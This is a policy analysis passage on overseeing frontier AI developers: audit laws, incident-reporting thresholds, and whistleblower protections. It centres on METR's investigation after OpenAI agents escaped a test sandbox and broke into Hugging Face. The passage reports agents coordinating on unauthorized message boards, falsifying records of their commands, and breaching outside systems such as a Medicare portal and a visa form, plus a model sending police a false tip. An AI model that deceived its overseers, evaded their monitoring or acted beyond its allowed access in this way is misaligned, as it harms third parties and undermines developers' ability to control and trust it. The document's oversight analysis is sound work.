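California's SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluations or audits. A large developer must report the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it can report that it used none. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits of safety practices, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. New York doesn't require such audits either, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

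In Illinois, large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must examine the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. Levi and colleagues explain that the audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and account for each deviation. Larkfield's auditor would therefore have to report a three-day trial, but would have no grounds to object to the 20 percent threshold.

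The bill passed by the state Senate, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, sets rules on auditor independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including full versions of documents that the public sees only in part. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material at the developer's premises. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the enacted law also has provisions on independence, access and security.

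State officials will see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send that copy to the state's emergency-management agency and its Attorney General. Under the Senate's text, officials who ask for access still get a redacted report. If Larkfield's auditor wrote two pages about the second, worse trial, Larkfield might black them out, arguing that they described a dangerous method.

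The Act calls for audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards." Accountants have such standards, and an AI auditor could borrow their methods for sampling records and interviewing staff, but those standards don't cover how many biologists a fair trial needs. The first auditors will also have little to examine, because the framework and audit requirements take effect on the same day. A developer that skips its first audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. A thorough audit could well cost more than that first penalty, although the publicity from refusing one would probably be worse.

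California has started by regulating auditors rather than developers. SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations." The chaptered text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets these organizations accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. They must not be controlled by the company or depend on it for operations or management. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organization that, for example, misstates something important in an audit report.

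SB 813 does not require developers to hire an outside auditor, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Each auditing organization must report to the state every year on its methods, governance and funding, but not on its findings about any developer. The bill does give developers one reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's having undergone an audit against a recognized standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Developers who take part for this reason will want an auditor who is likely to find that they meet the standard.

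A companion law, AB 1405, completed its passage the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the law creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The same article describes a Virginia law, HB 797, which requires a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors. A bill could reach Virginia's legislators early in 2027.

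Two members of Congress from different parties have circulated a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act." According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee verification organizations, which large frontier developers would have to retain. The Illinois Senate's text would let a developer follow a federal law instead of the state's only if the federal law required equivalent independent audits. Newsom's November proposal for mandatory third-party oversight would bring California into line with Illinois, but the Legislature has not acted on it.

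In Europe, providers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The AI Act itself does not require providers to bring in outsiders. The Code makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, and for a provider that looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The provider chooses the evaluator, but its model report to the AI Office must include the evaluator's available reports or justify their absence, so the Office should learn more from outsiders than Cal OES does. These evaluators test models, but the Code largely lets the provider decide whether outsiders should also audit its conduct.

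### METR's six days at OpenAI

For now, outsiders can examine an American developer's internal operations only with the developer's consent. The fullest public record of what they can learn with that consent comes from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They spent six days at the company over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

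METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail. OpenAI set the 18-day period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the investigators read came from the last seven days. OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise the company's own systems after July 13, but both were out of scope.

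The parties agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the hacking benchmark the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior.

The investigators agreed not to pursue several other matters:

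- whether the episode was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behavior and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were any good

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. In return, METR could state whether the redactions mattered. It wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*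 that the team did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

Within these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the benchmark was scored than to steal answers. The agents had also falsified records. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Every fake METR found was a small, obvious test, but an auditor can no longer assume that an agent's log shows what the agent did.

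METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it everything relevant. It started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back and supplied a much larger set. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. Financial auditors similarly test a company's books by tracing entries from one record to another. But both the transcripts and the message board data came from OpenAI. METR could request data but couldn't extract it from the company's systems, and it couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

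Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators also relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models, nearly two-thirds of what California proposed to give Cal OES for a year's work on SB 53. A regulator would have trouble repeating the investigation without free credits from the company.

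Working without a fee does not make an investigator fully independent. METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with developers, and that it was aware it might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It said these concerns affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The same concerns would probably affect any evaluator who hopes to be invited back.

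METR evaluated the agents but did not audit OpenAI, in the terms used here. A regulator could conclude from METR's work, with fair confidence, that the agents had coordinated the attack and that OpenAI had failed to keep them apart. The regulator could not determine whether OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework. It also could not learn what OpenAI's staff had known in May and June, which matters a good deal to California's lawsuit. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures."

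The investigation may still help an enforcer because it shows which records exist. The Attorney General can now ask OpenAI specifically for the transcripts, the contents of the message board and METR's private report, and OpenAI would find it much harder to resist that request as vague or too broad. METR regards the visit as an excellent precedent. According to The Decoder, METR had recently urged developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the investigation.

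### Who pays the auditor

Outsiders who enter a developer by consent, or under the Illinois Act, have one thing in common: the developer selects them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | What the outsider may see | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | No fee; OpenAI gave free credits | What OpenAI agreed to share | OpenAI in full; the public after redaction |
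| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Developer in full; the state and the public after redaction |
| Organization designated under SB 813 | Developer, if it wants one | Developer, at market rates | Whatever the parties agree | Whoever the parties agree |
| Evaluator under the EU Code | Provider | Normally the provider | Enough of the model to test it | Provider; AI Office through the model report |
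| Evaluation by the AI Office (inspector) | European Commission | European Commission | Documents and the model, by legal demand | European Commission |

Illinois and California both forbid audit fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again the next year.

Pollution auditing offers good evidence of how much this matters. The state of Gujarat, in western India, required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes a two-year field experiment they conducted with the regulator, covering 473 factories.

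The experimenters put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under a different system. These factories could no longer choose their auditors. Instead, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. A second team repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories soon after the visits. In the second year, the experimenters also paid auditors extra for accuracy.

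Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In response, factories cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in emissions, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. Since their competence was the same under both, the difference must have come from the incentives.

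The experimenters made all the changes at once, so nobody can tell from their results whether random assignment, the common pool or the repeat checks had the largest effect. Copying only the cheapest change might achieve little.

AI auditors face almost the same conflict of interest. An auditor that wants Larkfield's business next year has a reason to find the trial satisfactory, just as auditors in Gujarat had a reason to report that smoke was clean. A common pool to pay auditors would also be fairly easy to set up. Illinois already lets its emergency-management agency charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, and the Legislature could extend that charge to cover auditors' fees.

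Random assignment would be harder because it needs auditors who can do one another's work, and few organizations can test a frontier model at all. If only two of them employed biologists, any audit that required biologists would have to go to one of those two. Developers would also object, with some reason, to giving a randomly chosen firm access to their most sensitive systems. A state could partly meet this objection by approving a short list of auditors with good security and assigning them in rotation.

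A second team can measure the same chimney again, but a second evaluator can repeat a safety test only with the same version of the model. OpenAI, for example, had withdrawn the main model in the Hugging Face attack even from its own researchers. The developer would have to preserve each tested version and the raw results. Even then, two honest teams might disagree, because the result of a safety test depends heavily on the testers' skill, whereas a chimney reading varies within known limits. Repeat checks would work best on plain facts such as the length of Larkfield's trial.

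Gujarat also had a numerical limit on emissions and a regulator that received the auditors' readings and could act on them. The factories cleaned up because honest readings exposed them to punishment. Illinois sets no such limit, so an honest audit there would put little pressure on a developer that followed a weak framework.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protections that would serve the same ends. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and people to wait before moving between developers and auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could carry out the repeat checks. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations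 that evaluate models or might sell audits, including METR and Apollo Research. They therefore have an interest in the field's growth, but they also have more experience than most people in negotiating for access.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Auditors can do very different amounts of work before reporting that a developer complied. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much a reader must trust the developer to trust the audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organization, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

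Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which represents the best of current practice, as a starting point for frontier developers in general. Level 2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4.

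At Larkfield, a level 1 auditor might test the model and read the company's account of its trial. A level 2 auditor would also see the logs and interview the biologists, and would probably discover that the biologists had left after three days. A level 4 auditor would have to be able to rule out that Larkfield had forged the logs, coached the biologists and hidden the second trial on servers the auditor didn't know about.

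METR's visit is hard to place on this scale. The investigators read raw reasoning and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, which is more access than most outsiders get. But they had agreed not to examine safeguards or the company's response, both of which an assessment of the whole organization would have to include. They also couldn't rule out well-hidden tampering by the agents, even though they found the company forthcoming. An auditor at level 4 would have to rule out such tampering even if the company were trying to make that harder. The paper calls for research and early trials aimed at the two highest levels, and suggests that one way to deepen access is automated analysis of material too sensitive to hand over.

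Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its models and the software around them. An annual audit in Illinois might find Larkfield's safeguards in good order in March but not cover the model the company released in May. Brundage and colleagues favor combining periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring and a new review after each major release or serious incident.

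The Illinois Act, as Levi and colleagues describe it, doesn't specify a level of assurance, so an auditor who mostly read documents might satisfy it as well as one who spent months inside the company. The Senate's text does require the auditor's report to describe the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed. Unless the developer had redacted that description, a careful reader could work out how much of the audit relied on the developer's own claims.

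## Incident reports and what they miss

The laws rely on incident reports to alert states to accidents that happen after an audit. An incident report describes a particular event in which an AI model did harm or escaped its developer's control. The developer usually writes it, so it is still self-reporting, but officials may find it easier to check than a summary of risks. If Larkfield's model broke into a hospital's computers, for example, an official could compare Larkfield's account with the hospital's own logs.

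What incident reports capture depends largely on which events count as incidents. As of July 2025 there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Its working definition includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, which the laws mostly leave out.

### What developers must report, and when

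California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
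- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A frontier developer of any size must report such an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

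The 24-hour rule is weaker than it sounds because it applies only to events that fit one of the four definitions, and the first three require harm to have already happened. Suppose Larkfield's model escaped onto the internet and got into the controls of a chemical plant, but had not yet hurt anyone. SB 53 would require a warning within 24 hours only if the model had also deceived Larkfield in the way the fourth definition describes, though Larkfield would probably call the police anyway.

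Both California deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer does not have to report one it never notices. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but it sets no minimum standard for monitoring.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under the version the state's Legislature passed in 2025, the 72 hours would have begun once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. That version also covered some events that hurt nobody, such as a model acting on its own initiative in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. CalMatters reported that New York planned to rewrite the law largely to match California's wording, and the state did so in March 2026. Illinois also requires frontier developers to report critical safety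 incidents to the state's emergency-management agency.

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of models with systemic risk must report these incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay." The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

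| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
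| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The Code also requires signatories to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and then to send a final report within 60 days. A developer in California "may" amend its first report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. Follow-up matters because a first report, written within days, is likely to be wrong about something important.

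### Who can file a report and who can read it

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California through the same confidential portal that developers use, according to Cal OES. A company hacked by an AI agent could therefore report the attack. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it does not have to review those from the public. Each report needs only the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An outsider might struggle to explain why the event qualifies, since the victim of an attack rarely knows which model carried it out or whether that model deceived its developer.

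California's public-records law doesn't apply to these reports. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Neither office has to tell other developers about a danger they might share.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters points out that the public won't learn which models were involved. There are so few developers that if Cal OES had reviewed only two incidents, almost any useful detail would identify the company. The first report may therefore contain little more than the number of incidents.

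In the EU, incident reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Act protects confidential information in the reports and sets no schedule for publishing summaries.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the first difficult case for these definitions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. Agents running on the models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for information about the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

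The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a Politico article quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). One of the models was already on sale, and another was unreleased. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI connected the attack to its own test days after Hugging Face had shut it down. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on July 21.

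Whether OpenAI had to report this to California depends on the four definitions.

**Access to model weights.** Nobody was hurt, so this definition doesn't apply, whatever the agents reached.

The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct that SB 53 associates with catastrophic risk. But a catastrophic risk must also threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The more natural reading is that such a risk "materializes" only when the harm itself reaches that scale, and the damage to Hugging Face was far smaller. A lawyer could argue instead that the risk materializes as soon as a model escapes, even if the harm turns out to be small.

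**Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but this definition requires death or bodily injury, and the agents caused neither. The Legislature added that requirement to this definition and the one about weights in late amendments, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Without that change, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the break-in.

The hardest question is whether the agents' deception counts under SB 53. The law's exclusion covers an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore broader than the law's wording. The agents had also deceived OpenAI to some extent. Outside investigators from METR later found that some had falsified records of their own commands and that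 many had used an unauthorized message board.

OpenAI could reply that the fakes METR found were small and obvious and didn't subvert anything. It could also argue that an attack on one company doesn't demonstrate a greater risk of a billion-dollar disaster. These arguments might succeed, but the state might also win by answering that an autonomous attack by about 700 cooperating agents is exactly the kind of evidence the definition was meant to cover.

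### "Did not meet the threshold"

Two California Assembly committees had already scheduled a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity for August 10 when news of the break-in emerged. According to CalMatters' machine-generated transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow, head of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told them the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He described the companies' disclosures as voluntary.

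Snow did not explain how Cal OES reached this conclusion or which definitions it considered. METR's findings about falsified records came out later that month, so he may not have had the best evidence for the fourth definition. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing omitted that definition, describing reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the committees that he could not give a "categorical legal or policy classification" while the company was still investigating.

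Seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether any reports had reached the portal. He answered that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, and gave no number. He also said the agency had briefed developers on their reporting duties after the summer's incidents and was writing procedures for handling reports.

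Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She seems to have meant that nobody knew which companies the law covered, because she had just said that no company met its thresholds when it passed. By January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer, and xAI was the only other known frontier developer, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). OpenAI's duties under the law were therefore the least in doubt.

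Bauer-Kahan also complained that the incident thresholds left "gaping holes" in what the state would learn about a serious cyberattack. She told Snow that the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably be more helpful than anything SB 53 produced. Snow said Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds. In September, an agency spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That is a fair description of the law, but the Hugging Face break-in was not a routine cybersecurity incident.

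### The same break-in under European law

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the break-in, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is injured. On that basis, OpenAI had five days to report the break-in once it knew its models were involved.

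The AI Act alone would have left more room for argument. Its definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks, so a provider that hadn't signed the Code could have claimed that the break-in caused no serious harm to property. A provider could also have invoked the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model goes on the market, though that argument would have been weaker here because one of the models was already on sale.

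The notification gave the Commission an early account of the event, but only from OpenAI. GovAI notes that European rules don't require independent investigations of incidents, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they'd had.

### Four ways a report fails to arrive

An authority may not hear about an incident because the developer doesn't detect it, doesn't recognize its importance, has no duty to report it, or knows it must report it but doesn't. Several of this year's incidents involved more than one of these problems. For each incident, the table lists the problem that probably did most to keep it from the authorities.

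| Event in 2026 | How it came to light | Main reason for the missing or late report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents used unauthorized message boards from May | OpenAI noticed irregular activity at the time | Not recognized |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it in September | Not covered |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June | The Australian government learned of it in September | Not covered |
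| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face detected it | Not covered |
| Anthropic models broke into three organizations' systems | Anthropic searched its old test logs in July | Not detected |
| An Anthropic model filed US visa applications in May and August | Anthropic disclosed it in October | Not detected |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false tip in July | Anthropic found it in late September | Not detected |

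Incident reports omit incidents that developers haven't detected. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organizations' systems while acting as if they were still in an exercise. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company then stopped the tests, notified the organizations and brought in an outside group to review the incidents. Anthropic might not have checked its logs without OpenAI's disclosure, and other developers may have similar incidents in logs that nobody has searched.

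Anthropic took about two months to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the police criticized the delay. Even a requirement to report incidents within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay only slightly, because most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Hoefer also describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete applications. Some came in August, three months after the first, which suggests that Anthropic had missed the earlier ones.

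Incident reports can miss warning signs that developers don't recognize. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar misbehavior by its agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack but had not fixed the problem in time. A developer may see hundreds of odd results during training, most of which lead nowhere, but Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that OpenAI had seen red flags and "continued business as usual." A rule requiring developers to report warning signs as well as completed harms might have prompted someone at OpenAI to ask where the agents' behavior was leading.

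If Cal OES read the law correctly, SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack well within 15 days, so late detection doesn't explain why California received no report. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover the German website either.

The Medicare breach shows how little these laws do for victims abroad. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Either OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the breach until September, or the company knew in June and took three months to tell the Australian government. In either case, SB 53 did not require it to tell Australia, since the breach had injured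 nobody and posed no imminent risk to life.

SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, though it encourages them to. Guru said one of the models in Anthropic's three cases was not a frontier model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that would also cover AI agents and models that anyone can download. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that downloadable models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. Developers usually can't see what people do with a downloaded model, so requiring them to report incidents would produce few reports.

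No public case clearly shows a developer withholding an incident it was required to report. The nearest is California's allegation that OpenAI admitted to far more losses of control than it had published, but OpenAI had no general duty to publish them. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that developers are honest, because successfully hidden incidents would not be publicly known.

A broader definition would have helped with only three of the seven events in the table. The other four also required better monitoring or staff who understood what they were seeing.

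### The case for a high threshold

The most practical argument for a high threshold is that reports can overwhelm a small agency. Cal OES planned two positions for SB 53. If each of six developers lost control of its agents 80 times a year, the number California says OpenAI admitted to, the agency would receive 480 reports a year, or about nine a week. Two people could read that many but couldn't investigate them, and they might miss a serious incident. Ziosi and colleagues say that California's early decisions, including how to sort incident information, will shape its system for years.

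Incident reports also contain sensitive details. An honest account of a break-in may describe a flaw that other companies haven't fixed yet, and a government office that collects such accounts becomes an attractive target for hackers. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, stresses getting "actionable information to the right sets of actors." That could mean telling the owner of the flawed software before the regulator.

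The third argument is that mandatory reporting could make companies less candid. Hoefer points out that a useful report includes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to prove. If developers had to report every near miss, their lawyers might review each report and remove anything useful, and engineers might stop writing down their suspicions.

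These are good reasons to design a reporting system carefully, but they don't justify the threshold California chose. The state could ask for a three-line notice of minor events and a full report only on serious ones. SB 53 already exempts reports from public-records requests, which partly addresses the concern about secrecy. Relying on voluntary disclosure instead of requiring reports makes the most open companies look the most dangerous. When KQED reported on the break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED noted that Google DeepMind, xAI and others might have had failures they hadn't disclosed.

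The hardest problem is getting developers to report candidly. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and a trial of "safe harbors," which would protect companies from some penalties if they reported early and honestly. American aviation has a similar system. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally won't penalize an unintentional violation that a pilot reported promptly. Airlines and regulators have learned a great deal from these reports.

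But the aviation system exists to prevent accidents, and it works partly because the regulator gives up evidence it could otherwise use. An official who wants to verify that Larkfield followed its framework may need that kind of evidence. A state could resolve some of the conflict by protecting the report but not the underlying logs, so that Larkfield could admit a mistake and officials could still use the records of it. It could also deny protection to a company that reported a problem only after someone else had found it.

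### Attempts to widen SB 53

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for laws that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on August 21, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it limited to conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

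The proposal's monitoring duty would make it harder for a developer to avoid reporting by not looking for incidents, and its use of the word "could" would bring in some near misses. The definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the Medicare breach. It would not cover the false police tip or the visa applications, which involved no confidential information. It also would not cover the message boards, which were a problem inside OpenAI until the agents attacked someone else.

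OpenAI's request for more regulation drew some suspicion about its motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that makes AI control systems, who warned that the cost of monitoring could create a "moat" against smaller rivals but accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." California could limit the burden by applying the new duty only to large frontier developers, though a small company's model can escape too. Calvin teased OpenAI about its earlier lack of support for SB 53 but welcomed the request, because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

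The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and there is no sign that the Legislature acted on it. On November 18, the Governor published a state report that still recommended broader incident reporting. SB 53's definitions therefore cannot change before 2027.

The federal government moved faster, but only through voluntary guidance. Three agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published it in October to address incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that it covers any event in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It defines near misses separately and gives developers a way to report both. The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard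 to tamper with. The Hugging Face break-in would easily meet the guidance's definition of an incident, and the visa applications appear to as well.

SB 53 provides a way to give such guidance legal force. Cal OES may designate a federal document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the document addresses catastrophic risk and its standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose to follow the document would then violate SB 53 if it failed to meet those standards. But a developer that preferred California's narrower definition could keep using it.

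## Whistleblowers as a substitute for inspection

The biologists who went home after three days know that Larkfield cut its trial short. If one of them told California's Attorney General, the state would learn something that SB 53 does not require any official to look for. Protecting whistleblowers also costs much less than employing inspectors. The California Legislature called whistleblower protections "key instruments to increase transparency" in its findings for SB 53, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend partly on tips. The usefulness of tips depends on whom the law protects and whether people who know about safety failures would report them.

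### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for making two kinds of report, or from using a contract to prevent them. The employee may report that the developer has violated the Act, such as by failing to follow its own framework or making a false statement. The employee may also report that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the company has broken no law. In both cases the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected from retaliation.

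A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Such an employee may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Cal OES and journalists are not on the list. LawAI points out that the Act doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes public, even if the danger is imminent.

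Employees in other jobs can rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 confirms that this includes violations of its own rules. An accountant at Larkfield could report a breach of the company's framework to the Attorney General or to Cal OES, but would have no such protection for reporting a danger that involved no violation of the law.

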